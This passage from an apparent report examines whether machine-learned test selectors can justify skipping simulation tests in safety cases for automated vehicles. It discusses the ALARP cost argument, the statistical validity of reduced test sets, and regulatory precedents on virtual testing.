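Kläs and colleagues add a second requirement to the numerical target, that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable. Even after meeting the target, a developer has to make further safety improvements unless their cost is out of proportion to the benefit. In the earlier pool of 10,000 driving scenarios, running the 8,000 skipped tests at €20 each would cost €160,000 and find ten more failures, or €16,000 per failure. Few assessors would call this disproportionate if the failure could injure someone. Unless each test cost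 far more, the selector could therefore meet the numerical target and still fail the second requirement.

### Does a limited budget justify learned selection?

Supporters of learned selection can argue that every safety case already rests on a tiny fraction of the possible tests. Ten road and weather properties with five values each give almost ten million combinations, and a campaign of 10,000 tests covers about 0.1% of them. The French government's *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* accepts that the number of manageable scenarios is limited even in simulation. When experts choose the tests, they rarely measure how many failures their choices miss. A selector with a measured recall would at least provide an estimate of that error, and it could also cover more of the dangerous scenes with the same budget.

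This is a good argument for letting a model choose additional tests, but a much weaker one for letting it remove tests from an agreed set. An engineer who runs 10,000 representative tests can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If a selector removes 8,000 of them, the calculation is no longer valid without an audit or a correction for the uneven selection, even though both the full and reduced sets leave nearly all possible scenarios untested. DGITM (2023), the French ministry's transport directorate, raises the same problem for scenarios chosen by experts, asking how a restricted selection can stay consistent with a quantified approach to all events.

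An assessor can also challenge an expert's reasons more easily than a score. DGITM lists reasons for selecting a scenario, for example because it represents a whole family of scenarios or because it is rare but very dangerous. An assessor who disagrees with the selection can point to a missing family. If a selector instead drops a test because it predicts a 0.03% probability of failure, the assessor can dispute only the model as a whole. The selector leaves out tests that resemble those that passed before, so its omissions are likely to share a cause.

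The argument therefore supports using the selector to find more failures in a campaign of the same length, rather than to shorten the campaign. If the team keeps an agreed core of representative and protected tests and lets the selector choose tests for the rest of the budget, a bad prediction wastes some simulator time but removes no evidence.

### What authorities have accepted so far

None of the studies of learned selection in the earlier sections reports that an authority accepted skipped tests as part of an approval. Manufacturers rarely disclose their approval files, so this may have happened without being published. The closest public precedents concern simulation. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) reports that UN regulations on emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance accept virtual tests if physical tests at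 the same facility confirm the results. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers. The arrangement combines a check of the simulation model with physical verification and, within set procedures, allows simulated cars to have perfect perception.

These precedents support the use of a surrogate model more than that of a selector. A virtual test replaces a physical one but still produces a result that the assessor can compare with a run on the track, whereas a skipped test produces no result. Lambertenghi and colleagues also note that, under the UN's guidelines on validating automated driving, manufacturers should justify any extrapolation beyond the scenarios in which they compared simulation with reality. By analogy, a manufacturer would have to justify applying a selector's audit results to kinds of scene that the audit did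 not include.

Two proposals from April 2026 may give assessors a direct way to check for gaps in a manufacturer's evidence. SAE's *ADS* (2026) would let them name missing scenarios and request tests of them. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) explains how they could choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests, including virtual ones. With such powers, an assessor could pick 300 tests from the log of skipped ones and have them run.

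A manufacturer could build a precedent without skipping any tests. It would run the complete campaign for several releases and record, before each one, which tests the selector would have skipped. The results would show how many failures the selector would have missed, and of what kind. This would not reduce testing at first, but it would give an assessor a record across several retrainings, which a single audit cannot provide.
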